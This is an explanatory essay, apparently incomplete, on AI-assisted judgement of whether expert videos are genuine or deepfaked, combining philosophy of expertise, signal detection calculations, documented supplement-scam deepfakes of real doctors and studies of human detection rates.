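# Can AI assistants keep trust in experts accurate when experts are impersonated?

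## What warranted trust in an expert is and how it goes wrong

Synthetic impersonation is AI-made or AI-altered content that presents words as those of a real expert, or presents an invented person as an expert. It can take the form of a cloned voice, a generated video or a profile with made-up qualifications. Many people who come across such content now ask AI assistants, which are conversational systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok that are built on large language models, whether it is true. They may then believe a fake doctor or doubt a real one, and measures that reduce the first error can easily make the second more common.

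Suppose a man with high blood pressure sees a short video on his phone in which a cardiologist, Dr Hale, wears a white coat, names her hospital and recommends a supplement that she says can replace blood pressure tablets. He sends the link to an AI assistant and asks whether this is true. Dr Hale and her supplement are invented, but deepfakes of real health experts have already steered viewers towards supplements sold by a company called Wellness Nest. The man cannot test the supplement himself, and the video may show a real cardiologist giving honest advice, a real cardiologist giving bad advice, a cloned face, or somebody who does not exist.

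### Why lay people depend on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim without having any evidence for it, as long as they have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. If a researcher has done the necessary inquiry and a lay person has grounds for thinking so, the lay person's belief is rational, even though those grounds are about the researcher and are not evidence for the claim.

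A lay person who depends on an expert may be unable to do the inquiry, assess its results or even understand them. Hardwig still thought it rational to defer, because otherwise a very large share of beliefs in any complex society would be irrational and, oddly, people would become less rational as their society came to know more. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

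The weak point in trusting experts is identifying them. Hardwig wrote that a lay person might expose a few quacks by asking good questions, but only the more obvious ones. A lay person can also check an expert by asking other experts, as when a patient asks several physicians about the local cardiologists, but then has to rely on those experts too. Someone who has no way of finding out who the experts are cannot rationally defer to anyone. Synthetic impersonation matters because it pushes people towards that situation.

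### How a novice can choose between experts

Plato asked in *Charmides* whether one person can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up the question for a novice who faces two rival experts. On this account, an expert has many true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions in it, while a person with a reputation for expertise may have neither. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the rivals offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including degrees and licences), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

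Arguments help less than one might hope, because a novice cannot check most of the premises. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing. Goldman counted this as a real but inconclusive sign of expertise, and warned that quick, smooth delivery may reflect nothing more than coaching. (A generated presenter can be as smooth as its maker likes.)

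In Goldman's account of agreement among experts, the weight of an endorsement depends on how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose a cardiologist endorses 80% of the true claims about supplements that she meets and 20% of the false ones. Her endorsement is four times as probable for a true claim, so it moves a listener from even odds to 4 to 1. A second cardiologist, equally reliable and working independently, multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1. If the second person is instead an admirer who repeats whatever the first cardiologist says, he would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman showed that the same holds for a follower who only sometimes agrees, as long as he is as likely to agree with the first expert when she is wrong as when she is right. Fifty accounts that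 repost Dr Hale's video therefore add no evidence to it. If a seller faked the video, the original isn't evidence either, since the seller would have released it whether or not the supplement worked.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Track records may be the best evidence, because anyone can later check claims that only an expert could have made in advance, such as the date of an eclipse or which repair would fix a machine. People seldom have access to a track record when they need it, but experts with proven records train and vouch for others, which is why a medical licence is evidence of expertise.

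A clone exploits the fact that credentials, interests and track records belong to a particular person. The man with high blood pressure could look up Dr Hale, find twenty years of excellent work and correctly conclude that she deserves his trust, but still be wrong to think he had heard from her.

Goldman's programme may not work even without impostors. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that a novice has little hope of settling a disputed issue directly, and argues that judging the people who testify will not reliably give the novice a better justified belief either. This objection is strongest where real experts conflict. Whether a hospital employs a Dr Hale, and whether she recorded a certain video, are everyday facts, and establishing them takes no knowledge of cardiology.

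### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is worth having only when it is well placed, and has long opposed treating a loss of trust in doctors as the danger and more trust as the cure. O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* makes this point with two examples. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their own and other people's children to measles. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, describe the proper aim as "well placed trust and well placed mistrust", and name honesty, competence and reliability as the things to look for.

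O'Neill also separates attitudes from judgements. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, against 18% for journalists. Those figures record attitudes to whole professions. They don't help a person judge whether to trust a particular doctor on a screen, which requires evidence about that doctor. Impersonators exploit this difference, since a white coat prompts the general attitude without giving any evidence about the person wearing it. That evidence is also hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are to succeed, a difficulty O'Neill thinks goes very deep.

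Warranted trust is trust in someone who is competent and honest on the matter, held for reasons that track that competence and honesty. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust uses "warranted" more broadly, to cover trust that is justified, well-grounded or simply plausible.) If the video is genuine but the man believes it because of the white coat, he has trusted the right person, but his trust is unwarranted because an impostor in a white coat would have convinced him too. The coat is a credibility cue, a surface sign from which people infer that a source is reliable. If he checks with great care and a very good fake still deceives him, his trust is misplaced even though his reasons were respectable. Hardwig granted that this will sometimes happen to careful people. Calibrated trust is the related idea that trust should rise and fall with how reliable the source is.

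### The four questions inside "is this true?"

The man's question combines at least four: whether this person said this, whether the person is real and qualified in this field, whether the claim is correct, and whether specialists agree with it. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

| Case | Did this person say it? | Real and qualified in this field? | Is the claim correct? | Do specialists agree? |
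|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clone of Dr Hale says the supplement replaces tablets | No | Yes | No | No |
| An invented doctor says smoking damages the heart | No such person | No | Yes | Yes |
| The real Dr Hale recommends the supplement against the evidence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A real dermatologist explains blood pressure correctly | Yes | Real, but another field | Yes | Yes |
| The real Dr Hale reports a correct finding that is still in dispute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

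Any one-word verdict on the invented doctor's video would mislead viewers. If an assistant answers "true", it vouches for a person who does not exist, and viewers who follow the account may then trust next week's video about a supplement. If it answers "false", it implies that smoking is harmless. The real Dr Hale's bad advice causes the opposite problem, because an assistant could correctly report that the recording is authentic and still leave the man believing that he can stop his tablets.

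The questions also call for different evidence. The first two can mostly be settled from records. The third is what Goldman called a primary question of the field, which lay people cannot settle for themselves. The fourth is a secondary question, about the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Someone who knows the field without having advanced it can often answer this for a lay person. Specialist agreement is good evidence of correctness if the specialists reached their views somewhat independently, though Hardwig noted that even the best current experts may not have the final truth.

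### Two errors and two numbers

False acceptance is believing that a fake expert or statement is genuine, and false rejection is doubting a genuine one. Both errors concern the first two questions, so believing the real Dr Hale's bad advice is a different kind of mistake.

Counting errors is harder than it looks, because a person can avoid either one completely by giving the same answer every time. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, deals with this by splitting performance in two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. Let H be the share of genuine items that a person accepts and F the share of fakes that the same person accepts. Then

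d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The first number, d′, measures discrimination, how well the person separates genuine from fake. At zero the person cannot tell them apart at all. The second, c, measures response bias, the general leaning towards one answer. It is negative for someone inclined to accept and positive for someone inclined to reject.

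A hypothetical person judges 100 genuine videos of doctors and 100 fakes, then reads a warning about deepfakes and judges another 200. The last row shows a different person who, instead of a warning, gets real help telling genuine videos from fakes.

| | Genuine accepted (H) | Fakes accepted (F) | d′ | c | Errors in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 66 |
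| After the warning | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.99 | +0.50 | 66 |
| With real help instead | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0 | 32 |

The warning cuts the number of fakes that fool this person from 50 to 16, but the person judges no better than before, because for each additional fake they catch, they also disbelieve one more genuine doctor. A study that showed people only fakes would miss this and make the warning look like a great success. Warnings may well work this way outside invented examples too, according to earlier research cited in *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of deepfake detection. Stanislaw and Todorov describe an older parallel in juries, where the judge's definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent.

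In practice the warning usually causes more mistakes than it prevents, because most of what people come across is genuine. If only 50 videos in 1,000 are fake, the same warning raises the person's mistakes from 177 to 483. Leaning towards suspicion can still be sensible where believing a fake would do far more damage than missing good advice. How suspicious to be depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of error does, which neither d′ nor c measures.

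The split also determines what kind of help is worth giving. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) point out that people may believe false information because they cannot tell it from true information or because they accept nearly everything. They add that training people to tell the two apart would probably do little for the second group. A third cause they identify is that people accept claims more readily when the claims suit their existing views. A man who dislikes taking tablets could believe Dr Hale for this third reason.

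The formulas assume that the impressions people get from genuine and from fake items both follow normal curves with equal spread. When that assumption fails, d′ is no longer independent of bias. A person who accepts every genuine item or no fakes has a rate of 1 or 0, which makes z infinite, so researchers move such rates slightly away from these extremes before calculating.

### What an assistant would have to do

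For the man with the pasted link, an assistant would first have to answer the four questions separately, each from its own evidence. It would check the medical register and the hospital to see whether Dr Hale exists and what her field is, her own channels to see whether the recording is hers, clinical trials to see whether the supplement works, and treatment guidelines to see what cardiologists agree on. If it finds nothing on one question, it should leave that question open, even if it can answer the others firmly.

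The evidence would also have to be independent of the video in Goldman's sense. An answer drawn from web pages that copied the video's claims has a multiplier of 1, like the admirer's, though it would look like a second opinion to the man. And when the evidence supports it, the assistant would need to confirm that a doubted claim or recording is genuine as readily as it corrects a false one. A standard reply that any such video may be a deepfake raises c without raising d′.

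The man needs reasons as well as a verdict, because his trust is warranted only if his grounds for it track the truth. O'Neill and Bardrick warn that people with less time or knowledge often cannot find, follow or assess information in the public domain. A link to the register entry, with a sentence on what it proves, gives him something to judge by, which forty citations do not.

Goldman ended by asking what sort of "communicational intermediaries" might turn blind trust into justified belief. An AI assistant might be one, but it also adds a link to Hardwig's chain. The man now needs good reasons to think that the assistant's answer rests on good reasons. The assistant's track record also has to be on the relevant question, since a long run of accurate answers about blood pressure is no evidence that it can recognise a cloned face.

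## How experts are impersonated and which signs of credibility the fakes copy

A faker could have made Dr Hale's video in three ways, each leaving different evidence for a person or an assistant to check. The faker might have taken a real recording of a cardiologist, altered her mouth movements and replaced her speech. The original then exists somewhere, perhaps on a conference website, and finding it would prove that the video was altered. Or the faker might have trained a model on a real cardiologist's interviews and generated a scene that never happened. There is no original to find, but the cardiologist can deny having said any of it. If the faker made up both the woman and her hospital, nobody can issue a denial, and the only clue is the lack of a licence, an employer or colleagues who have met her.

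Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, distinguish mainly between impersonating a real clinician, which exploits authority the clinician already has, and inventing one, which creates the appearance of authority. Some fakers do both. Science Feedback (2026), in *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media*, describes French-language YouTube channels that impersonate medical professionals and sometimes use the names of real doctors. Fakers have also impersonated the late British television doctor Michael Mosley.

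*Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), an article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, identifies several uses for these fakes. According to *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor* (Campbell, 2026), they include product endorsements, disinformation, phishing and engagement farming, which means posting whatever attracts views and followers. The common advice to distrust doctors who are selling something doesn't help people spot engagement farming by accounts that sell nothing openly, as was true of most of the TikTok accounts that Science Feedback examined. In some countries, TikTok pays creators who have 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in a month for videos longer than a minute, as these were. Accounts with large followings can also be sold and used for other purposes.

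### The Wellness Nest videos

In the best-documented case, a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool, on 11 August 2025 to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. He was not, and *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025), traced what had happened.

Somebody had taken footage of Taylor-Robinson speaking about the north-south health divide at a conference of Public Health England, then the country's public health agency. In the altered version he explained "thermometer leg", supposedly a menopause symptom in which a woman who is too hot at night sticks one leg out of the covers. Other videos on the same account reused his appearance before a parliamentary committee that May. Eight more showed Duncan Selbie, the agency's former chief executive, apparently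 at the same conference, so the maker had probably found the footage of both men together. Because the conference stage and committee room already looked authoritative, the maker did not have to create a credible setting.

Taylor-Robinson was a careless choice in one respect, because he is a children's public health doctor with no expertise in menopause. A viewer who looked him up would have found a real and distinguished doctor in the wrong field, which should raise doubt even if the footage looks perfect.

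The script starts with an experience many viewers will recognise ("OMG that's so me", one commented) before it reaches the product. The fake professor recommends a probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplements company, and mentions ten "science-backed" plant extracts. He adds that "women I work with often report deeper sleep". This is the most effective line in the script, because viewers lack clinical experience and cannot check his. He then points to a link in the account's profile and asks husbands to pass the video on.

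The link led to Wellness Nest's shop. The company pays people who bring in sales, and some links on accounts posting deepfakes contained the kind of referral code shops use to credit these sellers. Full Fact could not establish whether the codes belonged to a formal programme. Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it, and had earlier said publicly that it had never used AI-generated content and could not monitor affiliates around the world. Full Fact also found a blog explaining how to earn money from the company with deepfakes, with links to guides on choosing people to impersonate, writing scripts in several languages, mimicking voices and getting past the platforms' detection. Wellness Nest did not answer a question about the blog. If many independent sellers were following such guides, closing one account would do little to stop the others.

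When the university reported the videos, TikTok replied that it had found no violations. When Taylor-Robinson and his children reported them, TikTok agreed a couple of days later that the videos broke its guidelines, but it left them up with limited visibility. It banned the account after Full Fact wrote to it on 24 September, and blamed the delay on a moderating error. By then the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views, 459 comments and 2,878 bookmarks. The process had taken over six weeks, even with a university press office and a fact-checking charity helping the professor. The video's continued presence on TikTok was therefore not a reliable sign that it was genuine.

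It is unknown how many viewers believed the video. Taylor-Robinson said a friend's wife almost did, until her daughter pointed out that it was fake. Full Fact determined whether he had made the health claims but deliberately did not check whether they were correct.

Similar fakes appeared on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube, and not all of them promoted Wellness Nest's products. Full Fact confirmed with several American specialists that TikTok posts showing them were fake, and noted that doctors who appear on popular health podcasts are obvious targets. In 2024 the *BMJ* had already reported that fakers were using videos of the British television doctors Hilary Jones, Michael Mosley and Rangan Chatterjee to sell supposed fixes for high blood pressure and diabetes. According to SciTechDaily, a retired doctor who helped to gauge the scale of the problem pointed to how cheap such videos are.

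The number of videos is less certain than the coverage suggests. eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation* repeats the *Guardian*'s report that Full Fact had uncovered "hundreds", but Full Fact's own article gives counts for particular people and no total.

### How common the fakes are

In Taiwan, scammers both copy real doctors and invent new ones. In *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled*, Chen reports for the Taiwan FactCheck Center that scammers have used the identity of the glaucoma specialist Da-Wen Lu since at least 2022. They first used it to sell eye drops that supposedly cured almost every eye disease, and more recently to sell supplements in several AI-edited versions. The chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital estimates that more than a dozen campaigns have used his own name. In one video, a deepfake of him promises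 NT$100,000 of his own money to subsidise herbal lozenges for lung disease, while a deepfake news anchor reports on the product. The anchor looks like a second source, but she adds no evidence because the same seller made both deepfakes.

In June 2026 the Center and Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security analysed 74 YouTube channels that regularly posted videos of invented AI "doctors". The thumbnails almost always showed a white coat, and nearly two-thirds of the channel names used the same few words, such as "health" and "retirement". Some channels with Chinese names had account handles in Vietnamese, Polish or Portuguese, probably because somebody had created them in bulk for other audiences. Fifteen of the 74 switched overnight from health to subsidies, wars or financial crises.

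These figures don't show how common such videos are. The researchers picked those 74 channels because they already posted them, so the number reflects where they looked. Science Feedback's sample has the same limitation. Its staff searched TikTok for "doctor advice", followed the app's suggestions and found 18 accounts within a few hours. How quickly they found the accounts is more informative than the total. Two videos on one of the accounts had drawn more than 14 million views.

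Kim (2026), in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* ("Grandma, do you watch health YouTube?"), reports figures that a South Korean member of parliament obtained from the Korea Health Promotion Institute, a public body. Of the 100 most-viewed YouTube videos about older people's health posted in April 2026, 42 used AI, and 24 of those posed as doctors or other experts. Only 6 of the 100 featured real experts. Kim does not explain how the institute identified AI use, and the figures cover only the most popular videos on one topic in one month, so they are weak evidence about health videos in general.

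Even so, they complicate the earlier point that a warning can cause more mistakes than it prevents, because that point assumed that most of what people see is genuine. Among the 30 Korean videos with an apparent expert, fakes outnumbered real experts by four to one. If the invented rates from the earlier example applied to these videos, the warning would cut the viewer's mistakes from about 13 to about 7. An older person who watches popular health videos in Korean may have good reason to start out suspicious, but the same suspicion would be wrong on a hospital's own channel.

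Platforms' own figures don't show how many fakes they miss. TikTok told Science Feedback that it had caught 99.3% of the violating content it removed in the third quarter of 2025 before anyone reported it. That percentage covers only removed content, so it leaves out fakes that TikTok never notices or clears after a complaint. The fake Taylor-Robinson was on the platform during that quarter. Victims' reports may also be incomplete. According to Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026), the chief executive of the American Medical Association, which has called on lawmakers to strengthen identity protections, thinks cases are under-reported because people are embarrassed. Baydili and colleagues treat the documented cases as evidence that the practice exists and warn against using them to compare platforms.

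### Why viewers take the cues for expertise

Impersonators benefit from posing as doctors because people trust doctors more than they trust the places where the fakes appear. *Trust in Physicians Exceeds Trust in Social Media, Family, and Friends* reports this difference and cites a finding that 63.6% of social media users during the Covid-19 pandemic were unlikely to check what they read online with a health professional. Most viewers therefore have to judge a supposed doctor by what they see on screen.

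In a classic experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles and changed only the source. For example, some students believed that an article on whether shops should go on selling antihistamines without a prescription came from a medical journal, while others believed it came from a popular picture magazine. Straight afterwards, articles with trusted sources had changed opinions far more than the same articles with distrusted ones, although both groups had learned the facts equally well. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because students had moved away from the trusted sources' conclusions and towards the distrusted ones'. They seem to have remembered the arguments but stopped connecting them with their sources. A viewer who learns today that Dr Hale is a fake might likewise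 remember the supplement next month but forget why he had dismissed it.

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar extended this kind of work to digital media in *The MAIN Model* (2008). Sundar argues that features of a technology act as cues, and that each cue triggers a heuristic, a rule of thumb that people apply without much thought. People who apply the authority heuristic assume that an expert or official source is probably right. The machine heuristic is the assumption that information from a machine is probably objective, because machines have no opinions or motives. The realism heuristic leads people to trust what they see more than what they read. The man with the pasted link may apply the realism heuristic to the video, the authority heuristic to the white coat and then the machine heuristic to the assistant's reply.

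Evidence on whether deepfake video misleads people more than text is mixed. In a cancer-prevention experiment that Baydili and colleagues review, people who saw a deepfake held more mistaken beliefs than people who read similar disinformation as text, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior beliefs. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* proposes that a familiar doctor's face, voice, posture and eye contact produce trust before any conscious scrutiny. This idea, which the paper calls "embodied authority transfer", is a conceptual framework that still needs testing. One experiment the paper cites found that people gave higher trust ratings to older-looking AI doctor avatars, and a faker can choose an avatar's age.

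A title is the easiest sign of credibility to copy. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed mock X posts containing medical statements to 180 people from 27 countries, most of them in their twenties. The researchers varied whether the sender's display name had "Dr.", "MD" or no title, as well as the sender's gender, whether the profile mentioned a relevant medical background, and whether the post linked to a scientific source. Participants rated how credible they found the statements before and after seeing the posts, and the researchers compared the changes.

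The titles "Dr." and "MD", which take only two letters to type, both raised credibility (F(2,177) = 9.86, p < .001), and their effects did not differ. The title accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how much people's ratings changed, which the researchers call a small effect. Gender, profile text and the source link, which would have let people check the statement, made no significant difference. The study was exploratory, and with 180 people it could easily have missed a modest effect of the link.

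Li and colleagues converted the ratings into weights for a model of how opinions spread. Each reader has a degree of trust in a statement, from 0 to 1, and a post from someone who endorses the statement moves the reader part of the way towards 1:

new trust = old trust + w × (1 − old trust)

Readers gave a post an average weight (w) of 0.183 when the sender had "Dr." in the name and 0.003 when the sender had no title. A reader whose opinion started at 0.54, the average in the experiment, would move to about 0.62 after the doctor's post and barely move after the other. In a simulated network with random connections, getting a fifth of the experts to show their titles cut the time to agreement from 2,023 steps to 763, so the researchers recommend encouraging doctors to show theirs.

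That recommendation holds only while the titles are honest. Nothing in the experiment distinguished a real doctor from someone who had typed "Dr.", so the title raised acceptance of whatever followed it. In signal detection terms, it would shift a reader's response bias towards acceptance without changing discrimination. A false title becomes more useful to an impersonator as more real doctors use titles and readers rely on them more. Li and colleagues found something similar when they added malicious accounts to their simulations. Stopping those accounts from posing as experts, for instance by verifying anyone who displays a title, mattered more than reducing their number.

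Viewers also respond to whether a speaker agrees with them. Hubeny and colleagues noted that people accept claims more readily when the claims suit their existing views. Agreement is even easier to fake than a degree, since a faker can write a different script for each audience. Campbell makes a similar point about supplement buyers, who distrust medicine but still want a doctor to confirm what they already believe. They see a doctor who endorses a miracle product as standing up to the drug companies. Both the message and the apparent credentials appeal to these viewers, so showing that the doctor is fake may not make the message less appealing.

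### Which cues cost a faker something

Goldman's multiplier shows why it matters how hard a cue is to fake. A cue is evidence of expertise only so far as real experts show it more often than impostors do. Suppose half of the genuine doctors who post videos wear a white coat, and only 2% of the unqualified people who give medical advice do. The coat then multiplies the odds that the speaker is a doctor by 25. If AI-generated doctors come to vastly outnumber other impostors, and 95% of them wear a coat, the multiplier falls to about 0.5. The coat then becomes a mild reason for doubt, and genuine doctors who wear one lose credibility.

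| Cue | What a faker needs | What it is still worth |
|---|---|---|
| "Dr." or "MD" in a name | A keyboard | Nothing, unless somebody verifies it |
| White coat, clinic, older face | A prompt | Close to nothing |
| A known doctor's face and voice | Public recordings | Little: anyone may have used the recordings |
| Scientific citations | A language model | Nothing until someone opens them and finds support |
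| Patient stories and reviews | A language model | Very little |
| Followers and an old account | Months of posting, or a purchase | A little |
| Agreement with the viewer | A different script | Nothing about competence |
| Entry in a medical register | A real doctor's name to borrow | Proves that the doctor exists and holds a licence |
| Confirmation from the doctor or employer | Control of their website, account or phone line | Strong evidence about who said what |

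Citations can be fabricated, even though they seem to give readers something to check. Baydili and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote six reviews on mental health topics. Of its 176 citations, 35 referred to work that did not exist, and 64 of the other 141 contained errors. The model is now old, but a faker doesn't need a better one, because a false reference works as long as nobody follows it. Citations and titles can also sway language models that are judging a claim. Thompson (2026), in *Fake Doctor Reviews Look More Trustworthy Than Real Ones, Study Finds*, reports that fake patient reviews often contain the detailed personal health stories that readers look for.

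Gaining followers and building up an old account used to take time. The Polish and Vietnamese handles on the Taiwanese channels suggest that operators now recycle old accounts, and newcomers can buy accounts that already have large followings. The Taiwanese cases also show signs of haste. The operators of three shops that sold products under Lu's name hid their identities and registered their web domains for only a year. One typical YouTube channel, "Peaceful Retirement Life", listed no website, contact details or other accounts. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but a more patient faker could pay for a longer registration and add a contact page. Many of the signs, such as the shared templates and recycled names, show up only when someone compares dozens of channels. A person watching one video cannot do that, but an assistant with access to search might.

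Evidence that someone other than the faker controls is still hard to fake. A medical register, for example, works well against an invented doctor, who has no entry, but fails against a clone of a real doctor, because the real doctor's record checks out. The only way to catch a clone is to check the message itself, by finding the original footage or hearing from the doctor or her employer.

Taipei Veterans General Hospital can tell callers that an advertisement is fake without examining the video. Scammers have repeatedly used its superintendent to sell pain creams, nasal sprays and kidney supplements, so the staff on its main phone line tell anyone who calls about a suspicious advertisement that the hospital's doctors do not sell medicine online. The same answer covers any new video that uses its doctors to sell medicine, however convincing the fake. It doesn't help with fakes that give bad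 advice without selling anything. It also depends on people calling, and many don't. Patients buy the products first and then get an appointment with the superintendent, which often takes a long time, to find out whether the advertisement was real.

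## Whether impersonation makes people doubt genuine experts

Staff at Taipei Veterans General Hospital learn about false acceptance when patients who have bought the product come to the clinic, but they have no comparable way to learn about false rejection. Someone who scrolls past a real cardiologist because the video looks like AI doesn't call or complain, even though they may miss advice they needed. Evidence about this error therefore has to come from experiments and surveys. Many studies test whether people can tell genuine recordings from fakes, but few test whether people have grown more suspicious of genuine ones, and hardly any examine whether that suspicion extends to the doctors in them.

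### How well people tell real from fake

Until recently, the usual view was that people barely beat guessing at spotting fakes. A 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, report that participants in that meta-analysis were correct 55.5% of the time overall and 62% of the time for audio, the easiest kind to judge. The fakes in those papers are now old, and results from 2026 vary widely with the kind of fake.

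Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 generated by Google's Veo 3 and two other systems. The viewers were right 60% of the time. They caught 79% of the clips animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a text description. They also judged 36% of the real clips to be fake, so they could barely tell the text-to-video clips from real ones (d′ of about 0.18). The clips showed historical scenes, films and landscapes. Viewers may do better with a person talking to camera, where lips and voice have to match.

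People did better in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), an experiment that collected 780 judgements. They recognised 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, which gives a d′ of 1.40 and a c of −0.11, a slight bias towards judging videos real. They were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, although they made more mistakes on the deepfakes. Overconfidence may also help fakes spread. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 AI-generated videos and 21 matching human-made ones on subjects including health, and found that overconfidence in telling them apart was associated with intentions to share.

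Some people who don't accept a genuine video are just unsure about it. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of 17,850 videos and could answer "uncertain", which counted as wrong. The reviewers were right on 71.9% of judgements about real videos and 60.3% of those about generated ones. The other 28.1% of judgements about real videos therefore include both disbelief and uncertainty, and the man who asked about Dr Hale might well have been unsure too.

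Voices can be even harder to judge. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people sorted scam-call recordings into human and AI voices and got 37.5% right, with a reported d′ of about zero. A score that far below half would normally give a negative d′, so the result is best taken as showing no useful ability to tell the voices apart, and the sample is tiny. Participants with anti-phishing training got 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong on average. In research cited in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, listeners recognized AI voice clones as synthetic about 60% of the time, but in about 80% of trials they took a clone and the original for the same person. Knowing Dr Hale's voice may therefore do little to protect a patient from a clone of it.

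Familiarity may even help the faker. In a laboratory study, *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), viewers rejected 28.24% of genuine clips of people they did not know but only 9.61% of genuine clips of familiar people. They also caught only 23.15% of the harder fakes of familiar people. If that pattern holds for doctors, viewers would be inclined to trust clips of famous television doctors, whom fakers like to clone, and to doubt genuine clips of a local cardiologist they have never seen. But the study had only about two dozen participants, and the familiar people included celebrities.

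Across these studies, people failed to accept a tenth to more than a third of genuine recordings. The studies used different clips and questions, so comparing their results by date would not show whether doubt is growing. That would require repeating the same test over time.

### Doubt about genuine speech in 2021 and 2026

Müller and Choong repeated an online game that an earlier team, including Müller, ran in 2021. The player hears a single clip of English speech that has an even chance of being genuine. They can replay it as often as they like before answering "real" or "fake", and then see the right answer and an automatic detector's verdict. The number of speech generators rose from 13 in the 2021 version to 138 in the 2026 version.

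| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgements | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Genuine clips accepted (H) | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Fakes recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Fakes accepted (F) | 27.1% | 28.8% |
| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | +0.10 |

Müller and Choong report the accuracies, and d′ and c follow from them by the formulas given earlier. They think players have become more sceptical of all recorded speech but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. They conclude that the main threat from deepfakes may be that people trust genuine audio less.

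That reading is right that players became more suspicious, since c moved from neutral towards rejection, but they also became worse at telling genuine clips from fakes, since d′ fell by about a quarter. If only their suspicion had increased, with d′ still at 1.21, they would have accepted about 69% of genuine clips and recognised about 76% of fakes. In fact, they recognised slightly fewer fakes than before. If only their discrimination had worsened, with no leaning either way, they would have scored about 68% on both. About three-fifths of the fall in accuracy on genuine speech comes from weaker discrimination and two-fifths from extra suspicion. On fakes the two changes nearly cancel out, so accuracy there barely changed.

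Even a listener with no bias toward judging speech real or fake would have rejected more genuine speech in 2026, because fakes now sound more real. A public campaign telling people to be less suspicious could at best undo the smaller part of this increase, and it would make them accept more fakes.

The comparison between the years has several weaknesses, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction. The game's rule for choosing fakes favours the ones players find hard. If players catch one system 90% of the time and another 60%, the second comes up about four times as often. The 2021 game used the same rule, but it probably had more effect in 2026 because there were more hard systems to choose from. The rule lowers both d′ and c. With an ordinary mix of fakes, the shift towards suspicion might therefore have looked larger, which favours Müller and Choong's reading.

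The genuine clips are a bigger worry because players in the two years did not hear the same real voices. The 2026 genuine clips came from three collections, one of them published only in 2022. Earlier work that Müller and Choong cite found that noise and accents mislead listeners. If the new genuine clips were noisier, players could have rejected more of them without having become more suspicious.

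The players also chose to take part in a game about spotting deepfakes, which would put anyone on guard, and they were mostly young. The researchers could not tell whether some people had played in both years. Players improved with practice, from 67.0% in their first five rounds to 71.0% after more than fifteen, but people scrolling through videos don't find out after each one whether they were right. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells one of the kinds of speech generator that the study covers.)

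The 71.2% average also overstates how often players recognised the kind of fakes a listener is most likely to meet. Players recognised 75.4% of the clips from an older family of generators but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which anyone can use. Measured against the same genuine clips, the commercial voices give a d′ of about 0.65. That d′ is the more relevant figure if somebody wanted to clone Dr Hale's voice today.

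### How much doubt is reasonable

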